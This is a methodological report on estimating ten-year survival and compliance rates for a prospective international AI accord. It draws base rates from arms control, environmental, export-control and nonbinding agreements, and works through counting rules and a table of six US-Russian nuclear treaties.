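# How treaty survival and compliance rates differ between arms control, environmental, export-control and nonbinding agreements, and what range they give for an AI accord

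## The four kinds of agreement and the question a forecaster asks of them

States have long made agreements to limit weapons, curb pollution, restrict exports of sensitive goods and declare common intentions. Many are decades old, so there is a record of which ones lasted and which ones governments complied with. There is no such record for AI accords, meaning agreements that limit or coordinate the development or use of advanced AI. Suppose a group of states signs one this year, and a forecaster has to estimate the probability that in ten years it is still in force and its members are complying with it. The obvious approach is to use the record of earlier agreements.

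An AI accord has several defensible precedents, and the choice among them may well move a forecast more than anything the forecaster later learns about the accord itself. A forecaster who thinks first of the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow will remember that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START are both gone, and will give the accord a low chance of surviving. One who thinks of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which every state has joined and none has left, will consider survival close to certain. One who thinks of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can easily be confident that the members will still be meeting in ten years, but will be much less sure that they will be following their own rules. For a summit declaration, it isn't obvious what "still in force" would mean.

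### Base rates

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. *Where Superforecasters Start* quotes an example from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner about guessing whether a particular family owns a pet. In their example, a good forecaster first looks up what share of American households own a pet (about 62 percent) and only then adjusts for details about the family. Forecasters call the general frequency the outside view and the particulars of the case the inside view.

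The order matters because people who start with the particulars tend never to consider the frequency. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Beck describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality sketches. They told some people that the sketches came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The participants could state the odds for a person picked at random, but once they had a sketch, they judged by personality and largely ignored the mix. A forecaster who begins with the accord's signatories and the mood at the signing can make the same mistake.

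Forecasting tournaments supply some evidence that forecasters who use comparison classes tend to be more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, ran a text classifier over the explanations that forecasters wrote in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In the larger of their two data sets, with 1,948 forecaster-years, using comparison classes had a 0.32 correlation with accuracy, higher than any other feature they measured. Among the 485 paid online workers in the other data set, the correlation was 0.18. These correlations are modest, and accurate forecasters also write more, though comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length did. The practice is now common enough that the guidance for AI forecasting agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) puts the base rate before the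 specifics.

These base rates are starting points for a forecast, not true probabilities. Beck points out that if 5 percent of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5 percent chance of having it. But if North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5 percent of past years, the chance of a test next year depends on politics, and 5 percent is just a sensible place to start. The same is true of treaties. The method can also miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) mentions while recommending it for cost forecasts. An accord on a technology that changes as fast as AI might be such a case.

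The harder problem is choosing which past cases to use, which forecasters call the reference class. Beck quotes the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1876 that any single thing belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that a narrower class fits better but soon has too little data. The choice can change an estimate greatly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, someone estimating the chance that annual US inflation would pass 5 percent could have gotten a base rate of about 20 percent from the previous 73 years, because it had done so in 15 of them, or zero from only the previous 30.

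A forecaster can just as easily pick a bad comparison class for treaties. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, reports that of the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, states had ever denounced (formally left) only 191, or 3.5 percent. This count doesn't support giving an AI accord a 96.5 percent chance of lasting, because it mixes labour conventions with disarmament treaties and omits two-party treaties, including the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. It also records exits by single states, which usually leave the agreement in force. Karvetski and colleagues, who favour comparison classes, warn against using one this crude, which groups cases that don't belong together.

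Beck advises working out the rate for several classes and comparing them. For an AI accord, the natural candidates are four kinds of agreement, or regime types.

### The four regime types

Arms control agreements limit the number or kind of weapons a state may have, restrict where it may place or test them, or ban them entirely. Some have only two parties, usually rivals, such as the United States and Russia in New START. Others, like the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), are open to all states. Most are legally binding treaties.

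Agreements vary widely in how closely anyone checks compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can confirm what states claim. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements fall into the fourth level, which has no oversight. The sorting came out of a two-day research sprint, so the exact share deserves some caution, but it still shows that inspection is less common in arms control than people often assume.

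A state leaving an arms control treaty must usually give advance notice and a reason, which most treaties don't require. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for instance, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". Helfer notes that such clauses generally let the departing state judge for itself whether the condition is met.

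Environmental agreements cover pollution, wildlife trade, fishing, waste and climate change. The multilateral ones are the relevant precedent for an AI accord, and typical examples are the Montreal Protocol, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species and the Paris Agreement. Membership is usually open, and nearly every state has joined the best-known ones. They are treaties, but their binding obligations can be limited. The Paris Agreement, for example, legally requires a state to submit an emissions target but not to meet it. Governments mostly report on their own compliance to a secretariat, and several of these treaties have a committee that handles cases of noncompliance, often by offering help. A state can withdraw by written notice, commonly after a lock-in period of a few years.

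Unlike arms control and environmental agreements, export-control arrangements restrict what members sell to outsiders and place few limits on what members do at home. They are groups of supplier states that admit new members by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment. Members agree on lists and guidelines, and each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own export licences. There is no inspectorate, so most of the checking consists of members telling one another about some of the sales they have approved or refused. These arrangements are not treaties, so a government could leave without formally withdrawing from one.

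Nonbinding agreements are the loosest type and the hardest to define. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is trying to define them. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) gives the wording that the commission's drafting committee provisionally adopted: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee used "participants" instead of "parties" to avoid the language of treaty law. National governments, ministries, agencies and cities can all make such agreements. Examples include the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 on European security and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 on AI safety. If anyone checks compliance, they usually do so through follow-up meetings or outside research. Participants can leave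 without permission or a notice period.

These types overlap. The export-control arrangements now in operation are nonbinding, and some lists of arms control agreements include them, so Wassenaar could naturally go under any of the three headings. According to Fife's statement, an agreement with no binding effect in international law can still have binding effects within a participant's own legal system. The export lists get their force this way, which helps explain how Wassenaar can fit two headings at once. Because of the overlap, the records of the four types are not independent evidence. If the same arrangement appears in two of them, similar results in both count for less. This report puts all export-control agreements under that heading, whatever their legal form, and uses "nonbinding" for nonbinding agreements on other subjects. An AI accord might also span these types, since one text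 could combine inspections of data centres with common rules on chip exports.

### In force, and kept

The forecaster's question has two parts, survival and compliance, which are easy to confuse. An agreement survives if it is still formally in force or in operation at a given date. A party complies if a named observer, such as a treaty committee, a rival government or an academic, judges that its conduct matches the agreement's terms.

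An agreement can survive without compliance, or end after its parties have complied. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, yet the Soviet Union, one of its original parties, ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for years while it was a member. START I, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, expired in December 2009. According to the US government, Russia stayed within the treaty's central limits for the full fifteen-year term, although the two sides never settled some disputes about the details.

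Legally, a treaty can remain in force even when a member stops complying. Helfer explains that a state that tries to leave a treaty in a way the treaty does not permit, and then stops performing, remains a party and may be in breach. So the chance that an accord is in force and its members comply is the chance that it survives multiplied by the chance that they comply if it does. With made-up figures of 90 percent for survival and 50 percent for compliance, the result is 45 percent. A forecaster who looked only at whether treaties were still in force would have estimated 90 percent, which is twice as high.

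Survival and compliance also affect each other. A government that dislikes a rule can break it quietly or leave the agreement openly, so if leaving is easy, some governments that would have broken the rule will leave instead. Notice periods limit this a little, because a state remains legally bound until the notice period ends.

### How agreements end

Formal withdrawal is the most visible way a treaty can end. A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, while a larger one normally continues among the remaining parties. But a multilateral treaty can specify a minimum membership. The 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, lapses if denunciations leave fewer than six parties.

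Many agreements have no exit clause. In a random sample of 142 agreements that Helfer cites, 60 percent had one, and fewer than half of the security agreements did. When a treaty doesn't address exit, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows it only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only with twelve months' notice. The drafters disagreed about this rule. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a report for them in 1963, wanted to presume that disarmament treaties, among others, continue indefinitely. The drafters' compromise leaves the question open for any given treaty, so if an AI accord had no exit clause, its parties would probably disagree from the start about whether they could leave.

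Countries that withdraw sometimes return. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for Good Authority, a political science site, count 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations up to 2022 and find that half of the departing countries came back. They interpret most exits as bargaining for changes to the organisation. Their data exclude informal bodies such as the G7 and treaties without a permanent secretariat, so the rate of return may not apply to most of the agreements compared here.

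A treaty expires when it reaches an end date that the negotiators wrote into the text. About two-thirds of the treaties in another random sample that Helfer cites had a finite term. New START had a ten-year term with an option to extend it by up to five years. The two governments used the option, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A treaty with an end date can still outlast it. The NPT took effect in 1970 with a twenty-five-year term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. A forecaster can easily find an agreement's term. If an AI accord has a five-year term, it will survive for ten years only if its parties renew it.

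Supersession happens when a later agreement on the same subject replaces an earlier one. Under the Vienna Convention, all parties to the earlier treaty must have concluded the later one, and they must either have meant it to govern the matter or have made it so incompatible with the earlier treaty that the two cannot operate together. New START replaced the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads this way in 2011. The Moscow Treaty formally ended but the cooperation continued, so anyone computing a base rate has to decide whether to count it as a failure.

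Dormancy leaves no such trace, because the agreement still formally exists but no longer produces decisions or constrains anyone. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, is still in force, but its last round of emissions targets ended in 2020. The political scientist Julia Gray, in a 2025 article for Good Authority, calls this "zombie internationalism", meaning that the treaties and institutions remain but countries act as if they did not. Nonbinding agreements probably usually end this way, since they seldom have an expiry date and countries have nothing to formally withdraw from. A declaration will nearly always still exist after ten years, so a forecaster would do better to ask whether its signatories have recently met, reported or decided anything under it.

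## How to count endings, exits and breaches so that the records can be compared

In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international institutions. According to Good Authority, only six of them are formal intergovernmental organisations by the usual academic definition, which requires a founding treaty, at least three member states and an independent secretariat. A data set could record the announcement as 66 exits, as six, or as none if the researcher waits for each withdrawal to take effect. If a forecaster compares one published figure for arms control with another for environmental agreements, the difference may therefore come mostly from how each was counted. The forecaster has to set the same counting rules for all four regime types before looking at any results.

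### The rules, in order

Records can be counted by agreement, by membership or by agreement-year. Counting agreements is easy and suits the question of whether an accord will still exist, but it gives a treaty from 1950 and one from 2020 the same weight, although the newer one has hardly had time to fail. Counting memberships (one state's participation in one agreement) suits the question of whether a particular government will stay. It is a weaker guide to whether the agreement itself will last, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that the departure of founding members can hasten an organisation's end. Agreement-years (one agreement in operation for one year) account for age, so they are the best unit for comparing regime types, but they take more work because every agreement needs a start date and an end date. A forecaster should measure survival as endings per agreement-year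 and count exits by single states separately.

It's better to count a treaty's survival from entry into force, when its main obligations begin, than from signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, so counting from signature would add thirty years of survival to the arms control record. People often ask for a forecast on signing day, when nobody knows whether enough states will ratify. For those forecasts, it's cleaner to estimate the chance of entry into force separately and multiply it by the survival rate after entry into force. Nonbinding agreements never enter into force, so the count has to start on the day the participants adopt them.

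The forecaster then has to decide what counts as failure. Threats to leave are a poor measure because, by some calculations, governments never carry out about 90 percent of them (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). Even a formal notice isn't final, because the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke it at any time before it takes effect. The United States announced in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, then negotiated lower costs for itself and rescinded the announcement before the waiting period ran out. The Gambia and South Africa both gave notice of leaving the International Criminal Court and later took it back (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

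An exit should therefore count from the date it takes effect, even though this can make the count lag behind the news. According to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, five states, including Finland, deposited withdrawals from that treaty between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and each faced a six-month wait. A count of notices on 1 December 2025 would have shown five exits, although none had yet taken effect. Forecasters should use such notices to update a forecast, but the notices don't belong in the base rate.

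When a state leaves and later rejoins, it makes sense to count each departure as an exit and each return as a new membership. The United States has left UNESCO twice and returned twice, and it has announced a third exit for 31 December 2026. The membership list in October 2026 would show neither of the two exits so far.

An agreement ends when it is terminated, expires without renewal, or loses too many parties to continue. Formal endings are easy to find for many treaties because the United Nations marks terminated ones with an asterisk in its list of treaties deposited with the Secretary-General. Whether an agreement is dormant is a matter of judgement, so dormancy needs its own test, such as five years without a meeting, a report or a decision. The five-year threshold is arbitrary, but the comparison depends on applying the same test to all four types and counting dormant agreements separately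 from formal endings.

Replaced agreements are harder to count, because the old text has ended while the cooperation goes on. Treating every replacement as a failure would give the worst record to the governments that update their rules most often. When a state ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age, for example, it automatically leaves nine older agreements. A sensible default is to stop measuring the old agreement's lifetime when its successor takes effect, record no failure, and then repeat the calculation with replacements counted as failures to see how much the result changes. This method also needs a limit on the gap between the old agreement and its successor. New START took effect fourteen months after START I expired, so START I counts as a failure if no gap is allowed and as a replacement if the limit is two years.

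Last, each agreement needs a single regime type. As before, export-control agreements keep their own heading whether or not they are binding, and nonbinding agreements on other subjects go under nonbinding. The remaining treaties go under arms control or environmental, according to subject. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran falls under nonbinding because it was a political commitment and not a treaty. Someone could reasonably object that its detailed limits and inspections make it far more like New START than a summit declaration. The best way to handle such a doubtful case is to move it to the other type, recompute both rates, and report any change in the order of the types.

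The alternative is to enter such agreements under every type they fit. Researchers often do this, and it does no harm if they only want to describe each group separately, but in a comparison between groups the same event would count more than once.

### Two counts of exits from the same register

Two studies of multilateral treaties, both based on United Nations records, show how much these rules matter. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) compiled the exits that states notified between 1945 and 2004. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, American Journal of Political Science, 2023) used a computer script to collect the actions listed in the UN Treaty Series and analysed those from 1945 to 2010.

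| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | 1,547 | 572 unilateral; 1,430 of all kinds |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Exits as a share of ratifications | 4.8% | 0.8% unilateral; 1.9% of all kinds |
| Treaties | 5,416 | 2,579 |
| Treaties that at least one state has left | 191 (3.5%) | 222 (8.6%) unilaterally; 349 (13.5%) in any way |

Helfer's rate of exits per ratification is about six times Schmidt's. They initially found nearly the same number of exits, 1,547 and 1,430, but differed in which ones they kept.

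Helfer counted routine exits. Some are what he calls "housekeeping", when a foreign ministry reviews its old agreements and drops those that no longer do anything. Others happen automatically when a state ratifies a newer convention. He excluded exit notices that states revoked before they took effect, and treaties with no exit clause.

Schmidt was studying how other governments react when one leaves a treaty, so he counted only cases in which one state left and the others remained bound. He excluded joint terminations such as the end of the Warsaw Pact in 1991, the move from the old trade agreement (GATT) to the World Trade Organization, and changes of sovereignty such as German reunification. He also excluded Greece's exits in 1981 from treaties it left because the European Economic Community, which it was joining, already belonged to them. These exclusions left 572 exits and lowered the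 exit rate by a factor of 2.5.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the denominator. Schmidt counts 2.3 times as many ratifications as Helfer, partly because his data run six years longer. But Helfer never recorded more than 4,500 ratifications in any five-year period, so six extra years can explain only a small part of a gap of 42,000. The larger part probably arises because Schmidt counts accession, acceptance, succession and automatic entry into force as ratification, and states often use acceptance just for amendments. Multiplying 2.5 by 2.3, and by 1.08 for the slightly different number of exits, gives the factor of about six.

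The order reverses when exits are counted per treaty. Schmidt finds that states have unilaterally left 8.6 percent of treaties, more than twice Helfer's 3.5 percent, even though Schmidt uses the stricter definition of exit. Much of the difference again comes from the denominator. Schmidt includes only treaties with at least one recorded ratification, and the UN's pages for about half of the multilateral treaties he collected list no actions by participants. A forecaster could therefore accurately cite Schmidt to show that exit is either much rarer or much more common than Helfer thought, depending on which rate they use.

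For an AI accord, Schmidt's count of exits is closer to what people worry about, which is a government leaving while the others stay. Helfer's count is better for estimating whether any member will have left for any reason. None of the percentages in the table is an annual rate. Helfer also divided the exits in each five-year period by all the ratifications up to then, and in ten of the twelve periods the result was between 0.5 and 1.3 percent, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent per membership per year. From the same data, he calculates that a state has left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days since 1975, which makes exit sound much more common.

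Both researchers leave out two-party treaties, partly because the records are poorer. Helfer considers the UN's data on them less complete, and Schmidt found that the register often doesn't show whether one party or both ended the treaty. The omission is reasonable, but it distorts any comparison between subjects. In Schmidt's data, states have unilaterally left 9 of 244 security treaties and 39 of 454 environmental ones, which makes security treaties look less prone to exit. But the 244 exclude the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties, two bilateral agreements that the United States left.

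Helfer's overall 3.5 percent also doesn't show how strongly exits vary with a treaty's age. Of the 265 treaties that states concluded in 1945–49, at least one party has left 37, or 14 percent, and the share falls for later treaties. He suggests that states may be dropping outdated treaties, or that treaties have a kind of shelf life. Both could be true, but older treaties have also had more time to lose a party. The 1945–49 group had been running for about 57 years when his data stop, and 14 percent over 57 years is about 0.26 percent a year. At that rate, only about 2 percent of the treaties from 1995–99 would have lost a party by the end of 2004. So some decline would appear even if new treaties were as likely as old ones to lose a party in any given year.

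### From a count to a ten-year chance

An annual ending rate deals with this problem. The rate is *d*/*T*, where *d* is the number of endings in a set of agreements and *T* is the total number of agreement-years in which an ending could have occurred.

To get from there to a ten-year forecast, suppose that the rate never changes. An agreement's chance of getting through a short stretch of time, Δ years long, is then about 1 − (*d*/*T*)Δ. Surviving ten years means getting through 10/Δ of these stretches in a row, so the chances multiply. As the stretches become shorter, the product approaches

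ten-year survival = exp(−10*d*/*T*).

Take five invented agreements and a forecaster who looks at them at the start of 2026.

| Agreement | In force | Years observed | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1976–2006 | 30 | yes |
| B | since 1986 | 40 | no |
| C | 1996–2011 | 15 | yes |
| D | since 2006 | 20 | no |
| E | since 2011 | 15 | no |

There are 2 endings in 120 agreement-years, so the annual ending rate is 1.7 percent and ten-year survival is exp(−0.167), or 85 percent.

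Agreements B, D and E are censored, meaning that their full lifetimes are unknown because they are still running. The formula adds their years so far to *T* and adds nothing to *d*. Averaging only the known lifetimes, those of A and C, gives 22.5 years, which implies a ten-year survival of only 64 percent. That average leaves out the 75 years in which B, D and E did not end, which are most of the evidence. Forecasting 60 percent because three of the five agreements are still running ignores how long each has lasted.

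With only two endings, 85 percent is a very rough estimate. If endings occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the standard 95 percent interval around an observed count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the 120 agreement-years gives annual rates between 0.2 and 6 percent, or ten-year survival between 55 and 98 percent. With ten times as much data (20 endings in 1,200 agreement-years), the best estimate would be the same, but the interval would shrink to between 77 and 90 percent. For most regime types, the available data are closer in size to the smaller sample.

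If no agreement of a type has ever ended, the formula gives a survival of 100 percent, which is not credible. The data still put an upper bound on the rate of endings. If the true annual rate is *h*, the chance of seeing no endings in *T* agreement-years is exp(−*hT*), which falls to 5 percent when *hT* is ln 20, or about 3. Any rate above 3/*T* would therefore have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing at least one ending. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no endings in 120 agreement-years, the rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent a year, and ten-year survival as low as 78 percent. Raising that lower limit to 97 percent would take about 1,000 agreement-years without an ending.

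The figure of 3 is for 95 percent confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other levels. At 80 percent, the bound is about 1.6/*T*.

The bound is a worst plausible case, so it shouldn't be the forecast. One common fix is to add half an ending to the count, which for 120 agreement-years gives a rate of 0.4 percent a year and a ten-year survival of 96 percent. This is a simple case of combining sparse data with a prior assumption about the rate, a method that NIST, the US standards institute, covers in its handbook on equipment reliability.

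All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because treaties don't end independently. A single government can leave several treaties in a few years, and five endings with one common cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Schmidt analysed only the first exit from each treaty because earlier research by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had found that one exit makes others more likely. They now write that one country's exit doesn't usually prompt others, but they agree that exits cluster in times of geopolitical turmoil.

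The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem, and for some agreements it is wrong. If ten agreements with five-year terms all run their full term and then expire, there are 10 endings in 50 agreement-years, or 20 percent a year. The formula then gives an 82 percent chance of surviving the first year and a 14 percent chance of surviving ten years, when the true figures are 100 percent and zero. For a fixed-term accord, the forecaster should estimate the chance that it avoids an early end, then multiply that by the chance of renewal at each renewal date in the forecast period.

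Rates can also change over time in agreements without an end date. A National Academies report on the reliability of defence systems notes that failure rates may rise as equipment ages. Treaty rates could rise or fall with age, since old treaties may become outdated, as Helfer suspects, while new ones may be at their most vulnerable before governments have built offices and habits around them. A simple check is to calculate what share of the agreements that began at least ten years ago reached their tenth year. This requires no formula and doesn't assume a constant rate, but it leaves out all newer agreements. If the observed share is far from exp(−10*d*/*T*), the forecaster should trust it more than the formula's estimate.

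### Counting breaches

Breaches are harder to record consistently than endings. An ending usually has a date and a document, while a breach may have neither, and there is no standard unit for counting breaches. Helfer points out that a breach can affect a single article or the entire treaty, so a late report and a secret weapons programme could each be counted as one breach.

The UN register is little help here because, as Schmidt notes, it misses states that stop complying without ever submitting a withdrawal. Of the 222 first unilateral exits it records, only two broke the treaty's own notice rules. In one of them, Britain left a European agreement on visas for refugees with four days' notice instead of the required three months. It seems unlikely that states follow notice rules this closely in general. More likely, the ones that ignore the rules don't submit a withdrawal at all.

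Estimates of compliance therefore depend on who judges it. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in 1979 that nations probably keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time" (quoted in Helfer's 2019 lecture). He may have been right, but testing the claim requires deciding which obligations to count and whose judgement to accept.

A treaty body, such as a compliance committee or an inspectorate, is one possible observer of breaches. Its members know the rules and apply the same ones to every party. But they rely mostly on what the parties report or on sites the parties let them visit, and members who are diplomats may be reluctant to accuse one another.

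A rival government often has better information, including satellite images and intercepted messages. The US State Department, for example, regularly reports on whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. But a rival may want to find violations, and outsiders can't check secret evidence. A rival government may also keep quiet about a real violation to protect a source or a negotiation.

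Outside scorers, usually academics or campaign groups, go through public documents and grade each commitment on a fixed scale. Their results depend on the scale, since a government that passes a weak law might get full marks on one scale and half marks on another.

Court and customs cases, such as prosecutions of exporters or seizures at a port, are backed by unusually solid evidence, but they mostly concern companies and individuals rather than governments. Nobody knows how many shipments got through, so a rise in seizures could reflect more smuggling or more inspectors.

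Different observers judge compliance in each of the four types of agreement. Rival governments make much of the case against violators in arms control, committees handle many environmental cases, export-control breaches tend to surface in court, and scorers grade nonbinding declarations. A difference in compliance rates between two types may therefore partly reflect who judged them. The forecaster should name the observer behind every compliance rate and, where two observers have judged the same agreement, give both results instead of averaging them.

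A fixed threshold for noncompliance also helps. A reasonable one is to count a party as noncompliant in a given year if the named observer found that it broke a central obligation, and to list late or missing reports separately.

Finally, parties that nobody has examined can't count as compliant. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking, when a medical trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients, and for how long. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, of which 60 submit reports, and a committee finds 57 of those in compliance. The compliance rate is 95 percent among the parties that reported. Among all parties, it could be anywhere from 57 percent, if the other 40 are all breaking the rules, to 97 percent, if they are all keeping them. Without evidence about those 40, the record should give the whole range.

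## Arms control agreements: how long they last and how often they are broken

Arms control has better data than the other three regime types, but nobody seems to have published a usable annual rate at which these agreements end. Researchers have catalogued what the agreements contain, which states ratified them and who inspects whom. A forecaster has to use the agreements' start and end dates to calculate how long they last.

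### What the datasets contain

The largest catalogue belongs to the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Centre released the first version in June 2024 and an enlarged one in June 2025, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The catalogue holds the 128 agreements that Wan and colleagues sorted by level of oversight, nearly 40 percent of which have no oversight. Several other analyses come from the same two-day sprint in April 2026, so they were done quickly, although the database itself was built carefully.

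Most of the inspected agreements come from a short period. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Any base rate for inspected agreements therefore largely reflects how agreements from the end of the Cold War fared.

The database is also useful for forecasts made on signing day, when a treaty still has to be ratified. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) measured the share of signatories that had not ratified, which was 28 percent for the nuclear weapons ban, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty. They tested whether an agreement's design predicts this gap, and found no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures,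 or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had a slightly smaller gap. The researchers explain the gap by domestic politics, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate. That may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from other literature and individual cases, because a null result on design can't show what does matter.

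The political scientist Sarah Kreps compiled an older and shorter list of 48 arms control agreements that governments had proposed since 1945. Of these, 29 (60 percent) entered into force. An accord that states have already signed should have a better chance of entering into force, because the list starts from proposals. The 29 include agreements that have since ended, so the figure doesn't measure how many survive.

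### A study of longevity that mostly measured age

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Denver, examines which design features go with a long life in Kreps's 29 agreements. Budlong recorded whether each agreement had a dispute settlement body, a verification regime, at least one nuclear-armed member and a mechanism for transferring technology. She counted an agreement as long-lived if it had lasted more than 24 years, a cut-off she chose from a plot of the 29 lifetimes. She then applied qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of features that accompany an outcome.

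Puzzlingly, agreements without verification tended to last longer. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal amount of verification, between too little and too much, but she doesn't claim that inspections shorten agreements. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification, including two export-control bodies, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which this report treats as a different regime type.

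The puzzle mostly disappears on a closer look at the formula that the method produced:

dispute body + no verification + nuclear-armed member ↔ long duration

In this notation a plus sign means "or". The formula predicts a long life for any agreement that has a dispute body, lacks verification, or includes a nuclear-armed state. It predicts a short life only for an agreement that has verification but neither of the other two features. Only one of the 29 agreements fits, Mongolia's status as a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which dates from 2000 and so couldn't have passed 24 years by 2021. Contrary to what the formula implies, six of the nine agreements with the most common combination of features, which lacks verification, were long-lived, compared with seven of the eight with the next most common, which includes it.

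The 24-year cut-off causes a bigger problem, because all seven agreements that Budlong coded as short began in 1997 or later and had not yet had time to reach it. She knew this but kept them because every other agreement in the sample was long. Her coding therefore reflects when an agreement began, so the thesis cannot distinguish durable agreements from fragile ones.

Budlong treated replaced agreements as still in force, so no agreement counted as having ended early. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 had a five-year term and START I ran for fifteen years, yet she coded both as long. She listed the 2002 Moscow Treaty as a young agreement that would probably become a long one, although it had been replaced in 2011 by New START, which has since ended too. She also listed the "Trilateral Comprehensive Test Ban Negotiations" as entering into force in 1997, which is odd because negotiations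 don't enter into force and the 1996 test-ban treaty still hasn't.

Budlong acknowledges several of these limits and recommends that later researchers use a hazard model, which estimates the rate at which treaties end each year. For a small group of treaties, anyone can estimate this rate from the dates the treaties began and ended.

### Six treaties between Washington and Moscow

The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, are the obvious precedent for an AI accord between two rivals. Six of these treaties entered into force and limited the two sides' missiles, warheads or missile defences. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the INF Treaty eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, the Moscow Treaty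 (SORT) and New START limited long-range nuclear forces. The count excludes SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never brought into force. It also excludes the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, both in force since 1990, because they restrict explosions rather than forces.

| Treaty | In force | Ended | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
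| SALT I Interim Agreement | 3 Oct 1972 | 3 Oct 1977 | 5.0 | Term ran out |
| ABM Treaty | 3 Oct 1972 | 13 Jun 2002 | 29.7 | US withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | 1 Jun 1988 | 2 Aug 2019 | 31.2 | US withdrawal |
| START I | 5 Dec 1994 | 5 Dec 2009 | 15.0 | Term ran out; New START followed after 14 months |
| SORT | 1 Jun 2003 | 5 Feb 2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 5 Feb 2011 | 5 Feb 2026 | 15.0 | Term ran out; no successor |

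The six treaties' lifetimes add up to about 104 agreement-years. All six have ended, so their full lifetimes are known, which is rare in treaty research. The annual failure rate depends on which endings count as failures.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Annual ending rate | Ten-year survival | 95% interval for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ending | 6 | 5.8% | 56% | 28–81% |
| Withdrawals only | 2 | 1.9% | 82% | 50–98% |
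| Withdrawals and New START's expiry | 3 | 2.9% | 75% | 43–94% |

The 56 percent figure is the chance that the same text will still be in force in ten years. It counts the move from SORT to New START as a failure, although the two governments were tightening their limits at the time. The 82 percent figure is too high because it excludes the loss of New START, which left the two countries with no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. For the chance that an agreement will survive or be replaced, 75 percent is a better estimate.

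Even that estimate may be too favorable. Under the rule that a successor must take effect within two years, the SALT I Interim Agreement also failed, since no treaty limiting long-range missiles replaced it until START I in 1994. Counting it gives four failures, an annual failure rate of 3.9 percent and a ten-year survival rate of 68 percent. One argument for leaving it out is that both governments said in 1977 that they would keep observing its limits, and for some years afterwards they also observed the main limits of the unratified SALT II. That might justify excluding it from a forecast of whether governments observe agreed limits, but not from a forecast of how long agreements stay legally in force.

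By a simple count, four of the six treaties, or 67 percent, reached their tenth year. The other two could not have done so without an extension. SALT I had a five-year term, and SORT, which took effect in June 2003, would have expired at the end of 2012.

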